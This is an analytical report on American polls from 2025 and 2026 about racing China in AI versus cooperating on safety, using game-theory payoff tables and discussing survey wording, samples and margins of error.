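# Public and elite opinion on racing China versus cooperating on AI safety

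## What the polls measure and the terms they use

The United States and China have the world's two leading artificial intelligence (AI) industries. Pollsters have asked Americans, foreign-policy professionals, and people in China and other countries how they see the two countries' AI rivalry, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one country will win, and people who accept it mostly want the United States to move as fast as it can. Others think speed itself is the danger, because developers in a hurry skimp on safety. They want the two governments to agree on safety rules, testing or a slower pace.

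Americans appear to support both racing China and cooperating on AI safety. Most want their country to lead in AI, and most think AI is moving too fast. Whether those answers conflict depends on what kind of contest the two countries are in, which game theory helps to clarify.

### Contests that one side loses and contests that both can lose

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. A game is zero-sum when the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and cooperating on safety. In each cell, the American payoff comes first.

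| Zero-sum | China cooperates | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| US races | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if China cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and both get 0. They would also get 0 if both cooperated, so there is, in the words of The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, "nothing for them to cooperate about". A person with a zero-sum belief about AI sees Chinese progress as an American loss in this way.

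In a general-sum game the payoffs need not cancel out, and both sides can gain or lose together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the AI rivalry belongs here. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) They arrive at these payoffs:

| General-sum | China cooperates | China races |
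|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both countries race, each gets 1 instead of the 5 it could have had. The number is low because racing carries risks that would hurt the winner too, such as losing control of the AI or a preventive war by a rival that fears domination. Only the order of the numbers matters.

An American might rank mutual cooperation best (5), followed by leading alone (3), mutual racing (1), and trailing a China that races (0). This person would tell a pollster that American leadership matters a great deal, because leading scores 3 and trailing scores 0. They would also back an agreement with China, because cooperation scores 5 and leading alone scores 3. These answers are consistent. A poll that asks only about leading and trailing omits the outcome this person likes best.

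Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the same structure for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call it a "trust dilemma" because each country does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to race if the other races, so the choice depends heavily on how far each trusts the other. The table gives a rough idea of how much trust is enough. Let *p* be the probability that China cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 5*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. Cooperating is better when 5*p* > 1 + 2*p*, or *p* is above one third. If the value of mutual cooperation rises from 5 to 10, the threshold drops to one eighth. The exact fractions depend on the invented payoffs, but the drop in the threshold supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that the worse a race would be, the less perfect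 a treaty's checks on cheating need to be.

Supporters of racing can reject these payoffs. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of their view, leading alone is worth 4, mutual cooperation 3, mutual racing 2 and trailing 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries prefer mutual cooperation to mutual racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. A promise without enforcement is therefore worth little. Distrust can also justify racing to someone who fully accepts the danger. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it would race.

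Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely disaster is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. With no risk of disaster, both players are better off racing. But unsafe play builds up a risk of disaster, and once that risk can climb past about 13%, two safe players have the higher expected total payoff. Two voters with the same values could disagree about racing because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 30%.

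The payoffs may also differ from one part of AI policy to another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt (another name for the trust dilemma). It is reasonable to want to beat China on capability and work with it on safe practices.

The tables also show the difference between two proposals. In a unilateral slowdown, one country slows or pauses AI development whatever its rivals do, and so risks the 0 in the upper right cell. In a conditional slowdown, a country slows or pauses only if its rivals do the same, aiming for the 5s. If a poll question mentions only "slowing down", respondents have to guess which proposal it means.

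### Five attitudes

Reports on AI and China often merge five attitudes:

1. who is ahead, the United States or China;
2. how much it matters that the United States leads;
3. whether a Chinese gain harms Americans;
4. whether safety is worth a slower pace;
5. whether the United States should make agreements with China about AI.

Who is ahead is a factual question, and the answer alone doesn't determine which policy to support. Someone who thinks China is winning may want to speed up, or may become more eager for a treaty.

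*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey by the research institute RAND. Respondents rated how important it is for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). A separate question was how concerned they would be if China became the leader. People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, which is some evidence that these are different attitudes.

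Even the question about China is an imperfect test of zero-sum belief. It concerns rank, which is zero-sum because only one country can be first. To test for the wider belief, a pollster has to ask whether Chinese progress itself leaves Americans worse off. RAND took the answers as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a must-win contest, though neither question involved giving anything up to win.

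Polls on the pace of AI can be misread as support for slowing down. In February 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. The question, reproduced in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), does not mention a rival or any drawback of slowing down. A respondent could pick "too quickly" and still oppose any slowdown that let China pull ahead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about policies: slow, heavily regulated development, and an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

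A trade-off question makes the respondent give up one good, such as speed, to get another, such as safety. Pollsters learn less about people's priorities when they ask for ratings of several goods one at a time. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll in which people rated human control over AI and competition with China separately, so they could rate both as extremely important.

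Mentioning a policy's possible harms can change poll answers a great deal. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Respondents presumably already knew that soldiers die in wars, but the longer question made them take it into account.

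Support for agreements with China depends on trust as well as preference. Someone may prefer a mutual slowdown to every other outcome and still oppose a treaty because they think China is too unlikely to keep it. That person may answer differently if the poll question mentions inspections.

### Samples, margins of error and question formats

Pollsters find respondents for online polls in two main ways. For a probability panel, they recruit people by random selection, in the United States usually from a list of nearly all home addresses, so that the results can be generalised to the population. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom answer for rewards, and pollsters weight the results to resemble the population. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind with official statistics in 2021. The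 average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Much of the difference seems to have come from people who made little effort and answered "yes" to nearly everything. Such answers could inflate support in any poll where "yes" means favouring a new AI policy.

A newer worry is that AI programs are filling in online surveys, but how often this happens is disputed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the best-known warnings are overstated, though one of the five co-authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies online respondents.

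The margin of error states how far a result is likely to fall from the one that the pollster would get by interviewing everybody. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains a margin of ±3 points this way: in 100 repeats of the same survey, about 95 would land within 3 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share near 50%, the formula is

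1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults from a probability panel. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,140) = 0.021, or 2.1 points, but *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 2.9 points. Weighting probably explains most of the difference, because counting some respondents more heavily than others to match the population reduces precision. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

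Smaller groups have wider margins. If a full sample has a margin of error of 2.9 points, a third of it, such as one party's supporters, has a margin of about 5 points (2.9 × √3). The gap between two groups of that size has a margin of about 7 points. These margins don't include errors from question wording or from people who never respond. The formula also assumes random selection, so the margin of error reported for an opt-in poll depends on the weights being right.

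A forced-choice question offers two positions and asks which is closer to the respondent's own view. The common alternative is to read out one statement and ask whether people agree, but some respondents, especially those with less education, tend to agree with whatever they hear. Pew Research Center therefore recommends a choice between alternative statements. But a forced choice between, say, safety rules and a lead over China gives no option to someone who thinks America can have both.

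In this report, "elites" means officials, legislators and their staff, foreign-policy professionals, and leaders and researchers in AI. General population panels include too few of them to be useful, so researchers mostly recruit them from lists or through professional networks, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Some evidence about elites comes from open letters, which show who signed but not how many people read the letter and declined.

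### What respondents had in mind

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it described as performing on a par with o1 from the American company OpenAI (DeepSeek, 2025). Anyone could download R1 and build products on it. DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores.

RAND surveyed 2,000 people in spring 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance". RAND's October report compares the survey answers with this plan, although respondents answered before it was published.

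In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request that the American government support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem of unilateral slowdown.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage.

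The AP-NORC Center began its interviews on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's call, when the argument over slowing down and China was fresh news. Pew polled in February, before any of this, so differences between the two polls may reflect the news as well as the wording.

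## Whether Americans see Chinese AI progress as their loss

The 2,000 adults in RAND's spring 2025 survey came from an internet panel of about 6,000 people. RAND recruits this panel mainly by random selection, as Pollard and Baird explain in *The RAND American Life Panel* (2017). RAND published the share of respondents who gave each rating, from 0 to 10, for the importance of American leadership in AI:

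| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 6% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 13% | 6% | 9% | 12% | 7% | 37% |

The average rating was 7.3, and RAND highlights that 37% gave a 10 and 72% gave a 6 or higher. When RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader, the results were almost identical, with 38% giving a 10 and 72% giving a 6 or higher.

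The two groups of 72% may not be the same people. They could overlap by as little as 44% of the sample (72 + 72 − 100), though the true overlap is probably much larger. At the minimum, 28% of respondents would have rated American leadership 6 or higher and their concern about China 5 or lower, and another 28% would have done the reverse.

### Is the worry about China or about AI?

RAND also asked people how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. In a regression that adjusted for sex, education and age, people more familiar with AI gave higher ratings to American leadership, but their concern about a Chinese lead differed little from that of people less familiar with it.

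RAND infers from this that people who know AI want American strength mainly to seize the technology's opportunities, and that worry about a Chinese lead comes from a broader sense of rivalry with China "rather than fears about AI specifically". RAND seems to reason that if people feared AI itself, those who know it better would feel differently about a Chinese lead, and they don't.

I think the part about China is weak, because familiarity with ChatGPT is a poor measure of fear of AI. People who have never used a chatbot may fear AI weapons more than daily users do. Familiarity could also make some users more impressed by what a rival could do while convincing others that chatbots are harmless. Those effects could cancel out and leave a flat line, even if all the worry were about AI. RAND also describes a slight upward slope for concern about China, not a flat line. To show that familiarity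 matters more for one question than for the other, RAND would need to test the difference between the two slopes, and it doesn't report such a test.

In May 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,068 American citizens from its opt-in panel whether American companies should share research with Chinese companies. For AI research, 10% said they should, 53% said they should not and 36% were unsure, according to YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026). For medical research, 39% were in favour and 31% against. Distrust of China probably doesn't fully explain these answers, because it would presumably lead people to oppose sharing both kinds of research about equally, and opposition was 22 points higher for AI. The 31% who would withhold even medical research may distrust China in general, or may dislike companies giving away their secrets to anyone. A matching question about British companies would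 separate those motives.

Naming China seems to make little difference to how many people are worried. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* reports that 16% of the 1,509 adults it surveyed in summer 2025 were extremely concerned about "foreign nations winning the AI race", 16% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or about 60% altogether. The pollster TIPP asked about China by name in late January 2025, in a poll of 1,478 adults for the opinion site Issues & Insights (2025), and found 28% very concerned and 32% somewhat concerned, also 60% in total. This is weak evidence, since the two scales differ and many people who read "foreign nations" will have thought of China anyway. TIPP also polled in the week when DeepSeek's success sent stock markets down, which should have raised its figure.

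Many Americans also fear what foreign governments could do with AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Together, these polls seem to reflect worry about a rival having a powerful technology more than worry about China alone.

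Repeating RAND's survey question would test its inference that general feelings about China drive concern about Chinese AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in March that most Americans still view China unfavourably, but that the favourable share has risen. If RAND is right, concern about Chinese AI should have eased since its survey.

### Pew's lower figure

Pew put similar questions to 3,488 adults from its American Trends Panel, a probability panel, between 22 and 28 June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of ±1.8 points and a response rate of 86% among the panel members Pew contacted. The response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Low cumulative rates are normal for such panels, and weighting partly corrects for the people who are missing.

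Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% of Americans said China is more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two are about equal and 33% were not sure. Among those who had a view, 55% put China ahead. On the day Pew published the survey, President Trump told the public, "We're leading China," according to Seth and Quaggin in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*.

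I wouldn't put much weight on the three-to-one margin. In its May poll, YouGov asked people to rate each country's AI research separately instead of comparing the two. The same share, 48%, rated each country's research better than average or the best in the world. But 12% called American research the best in the world, compared with 6% for Chinese research.

A poll by the British firm Public First differs even more from Pew's, with 51% of Americans putting their own country ahead, according to Futurism. Pew let people answer "about equally advanced" or "not sure", which lowers the share for either country. But only a quarter of the Pew respondents who named a country chose the United States (12 of 48 percentage points), so the extra options can't explain the whole difference. Many people probably have no settled opinion. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall,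 reports that 32% of respondents in the Gallup and SCSP survey couldn't say whether America was falling behind other countries, keeping pace or moving ahead.

Pew then asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 43% answered extremely or very important. Compared with RAND's 72%, this looks like a sharp drop in support for the race in just over a year.

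Much of the difference comes from where each organisation drew its line. RAND counted everyone above the midpoint, so a lukewarm 6 is in the 72%. Pew left out the people who answered "somewhat important", who were its largest group. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) has the full split, and RAND's distribution makes it possible to set the two side by side:

| Pew, June 2026 | Share | RAND, spring 2025 | Share |
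|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 22% | 10 | 37% |
| Extremely or very important | 43% | 9 or 10 | 44% |
| At least somewhat important | 77% | 6 or higher | 72% |
| Not too or not at all important | 22% | 0 to 4 | 15% |

With these pairings, the two surveys' results are close in the second row and differ by only 5 points in the third. Pew could have reported that 77% of Americans think leading is at least somewhat important, and RAND could have reported that 44% gave a 9 or 10.

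Matching Pew's labels to RAND's numbers is a judgement call, though, and "very important" need not mean 9. If each of Pew's five labels covers an equal stretch of RAND's scale, then "extremely or very important" covers everything above 6. RAND's share above 6 is 65%, 22 points more than Pew's. The gap between the surveys is therefore anywhere from 1 to 22 points, depending on how the labels are matched to the numbers.

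The top answers on the two scales are the easiest to compare, and 37% chose RAND's while 22% chose Pew's. Sampling error can't account for that 15-point gap. The distribution of RAND's ratings suggests one cause. Respondents chose 0, 5 and 10 far more often than the numbers next to them. For example, 6% chose 0 but only 1% chose 1, and 37% chose 10 but only 7% chose 9. More than half chose 0, 5 or 10. Many people seem to have used 10 to mean "yes, it matters" without weighing it against 9. Pew labeled every answer, so someone with the same opinion could comfortably choose "very important".

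RAND's top label may also have attracted people because a person can call something critical to the national interest without having strong feelings about AI. RAND asked about using AI as well as developing it, which gives people who care about the economy more to agree with. Question order could matter too. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about importance immediately after asking who is more advanced, so many respondents had just said that China was ahead. That might make leadership feel urgent or second place feel tolerable.

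Opinion may also have cooled. RAND polled shortly after DeepSeek's release, and Pew polled more than a year later, when that shock had faded. The two surveys can't show how much of the gap this explains, because their questions differed.

Other polls also show how much the answer options matter. Gallup and SCSP found that 79% think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In May 2026, YouGov ran a survey for American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China. The survey let people reject the idea of a race altogether, and a quarter of them did. Of the 1,000 people surveyed, weighted to match registered voters, 32% called winning the AI race very important and 18% somewhat important (American Compass AI and China Survey, 2026). The survey's summary gives the total as 54%, but the shares in its chart add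 up to 50%.

### Why questions about the leader can't detect zero-sum beliefs

Only one country can be first, so everybody who understands the word "leader" will agree that the United States loses its lead if China takes it, even if they think Chinese progress is good for Americans.

People can be concerned about China taking the lead in AI without thinking that Chinese progress makes Americans worse off. Suppose AI is worth 100 to the United States and 80 to China, in some unit of national benefit, and Chinese researchers then discover a much cheaper way to train it. One person expects American companies to copy the method, which raises the American benefit to 115 and the Chinese benefit to 130. Another expects Chinese companies to take American customers, which raises the Chinese benefit to 130 but lowers the American benefit to 85. Both expect China to take the lead, and both might tell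 RAND that this would concern them at 10 out of 10, the first out of pride and the second out of fear for American jobs.

Survey questions about AI leadership measure how much people care whether the United States gets more from AI than China does. Questions about zero-sum belief measure what people think happens to what the United States gets when China gets more. In a strictly zero-sum contest the total is fixed, so every Chinese gain is an equal American loss. How much people care about leading doesn't show whether they believe the total is fixed.

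The opposite mistake is also possible. A person who gives American leadership a 0 may still expect Chinese AI to be used for cyberattacks on American hospitals, and so see Chinese progress as a loss without caring about being first.

Pew's June survey found that 51% of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while only 7% expect it to narrow the gap. This does not necessarily mean they expect rich countries to gain at the expense of poor ones, since the gap would also widen if every country gained but rich countries gained more.

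Military power is the one area where falling behind and being harmed are largely the same thing. Weapons are useful to the extent that they are better than the other side's, so someone who thinks of AI mainly as a weapon is right to treat a lost lead as a loss. Some Americans seem to reason this way. When Gallup and SCSP asked about developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, 39% were in favour and 48% against. When they asked people to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Some of the 10s in RAND's survey surely come from people who think of AI mainly as a weapon, but RAND's questions can't show how many.

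### Polls that come closer to asking about harm

No pollster appears to have published the obvious question, whether an advance in Chinese AI is good, bad or neutral for the United States. The format is common, and Gallup and SCSP used a similar one for AI in general. They found that 37% expect advances in AI to make national security risks better, 41% worse, and 15% neither.

The nearest thing for Chinese AI is a poll that Morning Consult ran for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation. It surveyed 2,076 registered voters from 13 to 15 February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released R1. The question told them that China's rapid advances had brought its latest models level with American ones, and asked which of three statements best matched their view. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) gives the results:

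| Statement about China's AI advances | Share |
|---|---|
| They threaten national security and make Americans less safe | 47% |
| They could let China overtake the US economy, costing American businesses and jobs | 30% |
| Not concerned | 23% |

On ARI's question, 77% chose a statement in which Chinese progress harms Americans. This is the best available evidence that most Americans see that progress as their loss, but the question pushes people towards that answer. Two of its three statements describe a harm and none describes a benefit, so someone who expected cheaper AI products from China would have had to choose "not concerned", along with people who see no effect either way. Unlike most of ARI's other questions, it had no "don't know" option. When ARI asked directly how concerned people were that Chinese advances could threaten national security, 46% were very concerned, 28% somewhat,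 12% slightly and 7% not at all, while 7% had no opinion.

American Compass, unlike ARI, offered an answer in which everybody gains, and 25% chose it: "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress." The share who think progress is good for everyone is probably higher, because a person could believe that and still want the United States to win, but had to pick one answer. On the other hand, the statement is about progress in general, and some people who agree with it might make an exception for China.

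In the same poll, American Compass asked the 909 respondents who would ban sales of at least the most advanced AI chips to China which argument for restrictions they found most convincing. About one in six chose the zero-sum argument that the two countries are in a race and "Anything we sell to China helps them and hurts us." Among those who wanted to ban all chip sales, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. I find this more informative than the questions about winning, since one would most expect supporters of chip bans to see the contest as zero-sum. They may still accept the zero-sum argument, but most found another one more convincing.

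A poll about Chinese power in general suggests that many Americans value their country's power but don't expect to be harmed if China surpasses it. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,500 adults that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, designed in late 2025. Three quarters of respondents said it was important to them that the United States has power and influence around the world. But when asked how their own lives would change if China became more powerful than the United States, 54% expected no change and 8% expected improvement, so 62% expected no harm. Only 14% thought their lives would get much worse.

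AI may seem more threatening to people than power in general, since they can picture specific harms such as hacking or lost jobs. If they view the two alike, many of those who told RAND that American leadership is critical wouldn't expect to suffer personally from losing it. A person can also think the country would be worse off while their own life goes on as before. ARI's question mentioned safety and jobs, while Carnegie's mentioned neither, which may explain part of the gap between ARI's 77% and Carnegie's 38% who expected their lives to get worse.

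The best way to detect a zero-sum belief is to ask about each country separately, as YouGov did for trade in its May 2026 poll. In that poll, 49% of Americans said trade with China makes the United States better off, and 13% said it makes the United States worse off. When asked about the effect on China, 55% said better off and 5% said worse off. People with a zero-sum view of trade must think one of the two countries loses, so at most 18% (13 + 5) could hold that view, and the real share is probably smaller.

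Asking about each country separately can also show that people think both sides lose. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that 72% think tariffs on Chinese imports have hurt China's economy and 66% think they have hurt the US economy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 38% think the tariffs have hurt both economies.

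The same pair of questions would work for AI. A pollster could ask whether a major Chinese advance would leave China better or worse off, and then ask the same about the United States. People who expect China to gain and America to lose would hold a zero-sum belief. People who expect both to lose, perhaps because they think the technology is dangerous whoever builds it, would look just as worried in a survey like RAND's, but they would have a reason to want an agreement with China.

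## Choosing between safety rules and a lead over China

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, because asking how much American leadership matters doesn't show what people would give up for it. Respondents usually choose the rules, but the share who do depends on the downside the pollster describes. When the downside is slower development, about nine in ten of those with an opinion choose rules. When it is China becoming the world leader, fewer than six in ten do, in the one such poll with published figures.

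### Rules that slow development

In a nationally representative 2025 survey, Gallup and SCSP asked respondents to choose between two positions. One was that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that means developing AI more slowly. The other was that it should develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing those rules. In results Gallup published that September, Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. SCSP is mainly concerned with America's ability to compete in technology, so it had little reason to steer people towards rules.

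This question is fairer than most because it states a drawback for each position. But its wording may still favour rules. "Maintain" implies that the rules already exist, and giving up a protection can sound worse than declining to add one. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so a person who only wants to keep hackers away from their medical records would choose the rules too. Gallup didn't ask respondents which rules they had in mind.

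Most people who chose rules also care about the lead. In the same survey, 79% said it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% of the sample (80 + 79 − 100) want both the rules and the lead, or about three quarters of those who chose rules. These people may be willing to risk the lead, or they may think the United States can keep it while developing AI more slowly. The trade-off question didn't mention any other country, so the answers don't show which.

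Attitudes to AI seem to affect this choice. Among those who chose rules, 30% trust AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who chose speed. Gallup and SCSP surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust is still low and largely unchanged. The summary gives no new figure for the trade-off, but if the preference for rules follows distrust, that preference has probably not changed much.

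Quinnipiac University asked American adults a similar question in September 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86% support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% oppose it. Quinnipiac asked about a single proposal, so the 86% may include some people who tend to agree with any proposal.

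Many respondents want AI to slow down anyway, so they give up nothing by choosing safety standards. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents said this in the AP-NORC poll, whose interviews also began in September 2026. The other 36% are more informative, because the choice involves a sacrifice for them. If the two samples are alike, at least 22% of Americans (86 − 64) are in this group and would still accept slower development in return for safety standards, which is a majority of the group.

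### Careful development or a lead over China

In December 2025 Fox News brought China into the question. It asked what the top priority for American policy on AI development should be, and Fox News (2025) gives the exact options and results:

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 19% |
| "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" | 80% |
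| Don't know | 1% |

A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran this poll for Fox between 12 and 15 December. The 1,001 registered voters were drawn at random from a national voter file, and live interviewers questioned about three quarters of them by phone. The sample is therefore one of the better ones in this section.

The question's wording makes the 80% result less impressive. Fox gave China as a reason for speed but didn't tell respondents that careful development would mean losing America's lead. Voters who expect careful American companies to stay ahead anyway could easily choose the careful option, and few people would argue against being careful. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, treats the 80% as support for a slower pace, though neither option included the word "slow".

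A later Fox poll suggests that mentioning China made little difference. In May 2026, Fox asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first, without mentioning China. The split was again 80% to 19%, with the majority choosing the public interest (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The comparison isn't clean because the two questions differ in other ways, and both results may reflect a general preference for caution.

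Voters can favor careful development and still worry about China. Three weeks before Fox's December poll, TechNet (2025), an association of technology companies, released a survey of 1,978 registered voters in which 69% said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. Unless the two samples were very different, many of those worried voters would have chosen careful development in Fox's poll. TechNet didn't ask voters to weigh this concern against safety.

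Pollsters were asking questions like Fox's before the DeepSeek shock. In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it attractive to people worried about China as well as those worried about AI.

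Another of the institute's questions had the same problem. Half of respondents said the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing, while 23% preferred building one as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. But "any country" includes China, so the cautious choice didn't involve letting China go first.

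### Rules that could cost the lead

Pollsters ask a harder question when they mention that America might lose its lead. Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, asked a mild version in October 2026, surveying 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio. In both states, 67% wanted "reasonable" safety measures for AI, even if that meant America was "not always first" in the race. About a quarter preferred to put innovation first with fewer rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that Inquire didn't disclose who paid for the poll. The word "reasonable" makes the measures easier to support, and "not always first" could still mean first most of the time.

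In a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted between 3 and 7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Swartz is the company's head of product and mentions no outside client. The article does not give the size of the majority, which would matter to a politician, and the full tables are available only to people who sign up to Change Research's data portal.

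In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters about stricter domestic rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party group favoured them. For the 2026 question, Swartz reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, so Republican support may have been below half. If so, naming China as the beneficiary probably reduced Republican support for the rules, though news over the intervening year may also have contributed.

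Napolitan News Service, a polling and news outlet, asked the most starkly worded question. It surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March 2026, paying for the poll as a service to its members, and asked which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation, or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation and 23% were unsure. The margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 5 points by the formula for random samples, so the lead for regulation is probably real, but it is far smaller than in the other polls.

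The table compares the results. The last column leaves out people who were unsure, because pollsters differ in how readily they accept that answer.

| Poll | Stated cost of rules or caution | For rules or caution | Against | For, as a share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% | 91% |
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 90% |
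| Fox News, December 2025 | None, but China is the reason for speed | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Inquire, Iowa, October 2026 | US not always first | 67% | 24% | 74% |
| Inquire, Ohio, October 2026 | US not always first | 67% | 26% | 72% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Lead potentially ceded to China | Majority | Not in the article's text | – |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might become world leader | 43% | 33% | 57% |

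Support for rules falls as the stated downside grows, but the downside probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Napolitan asked people to compare risks instead of choosing a policy, and its question mentioned a bad consequence of strict regulation but none of limited regulation. Inquire polled only two states, both with Senate seats that Republicans were trying to hold. Measuring the effect of the downside alone requires a survey experiment, in which otherwise identical groups see different versions of one question.

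*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Politico Poll surveyed over 2,000 adults in September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that 63% see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were "split" on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Despite widespread fear of catastrophe, there was no clear majority for caution when the question tied it to losing ground.

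These polls suggest that between about two fifths and two thirds of voters favor safety rules when they hear that the lead over China is at risk, while a quarter to a third favor protecting the lead. The 80% figures that advocates of regulation cite come from questions that pose an easier choice.

### Wanting the rules and the lead

In Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority wanted stricter AI rules at home, and a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and slow China's AI development. These majorities must overlap, so at least some respondents held both views.

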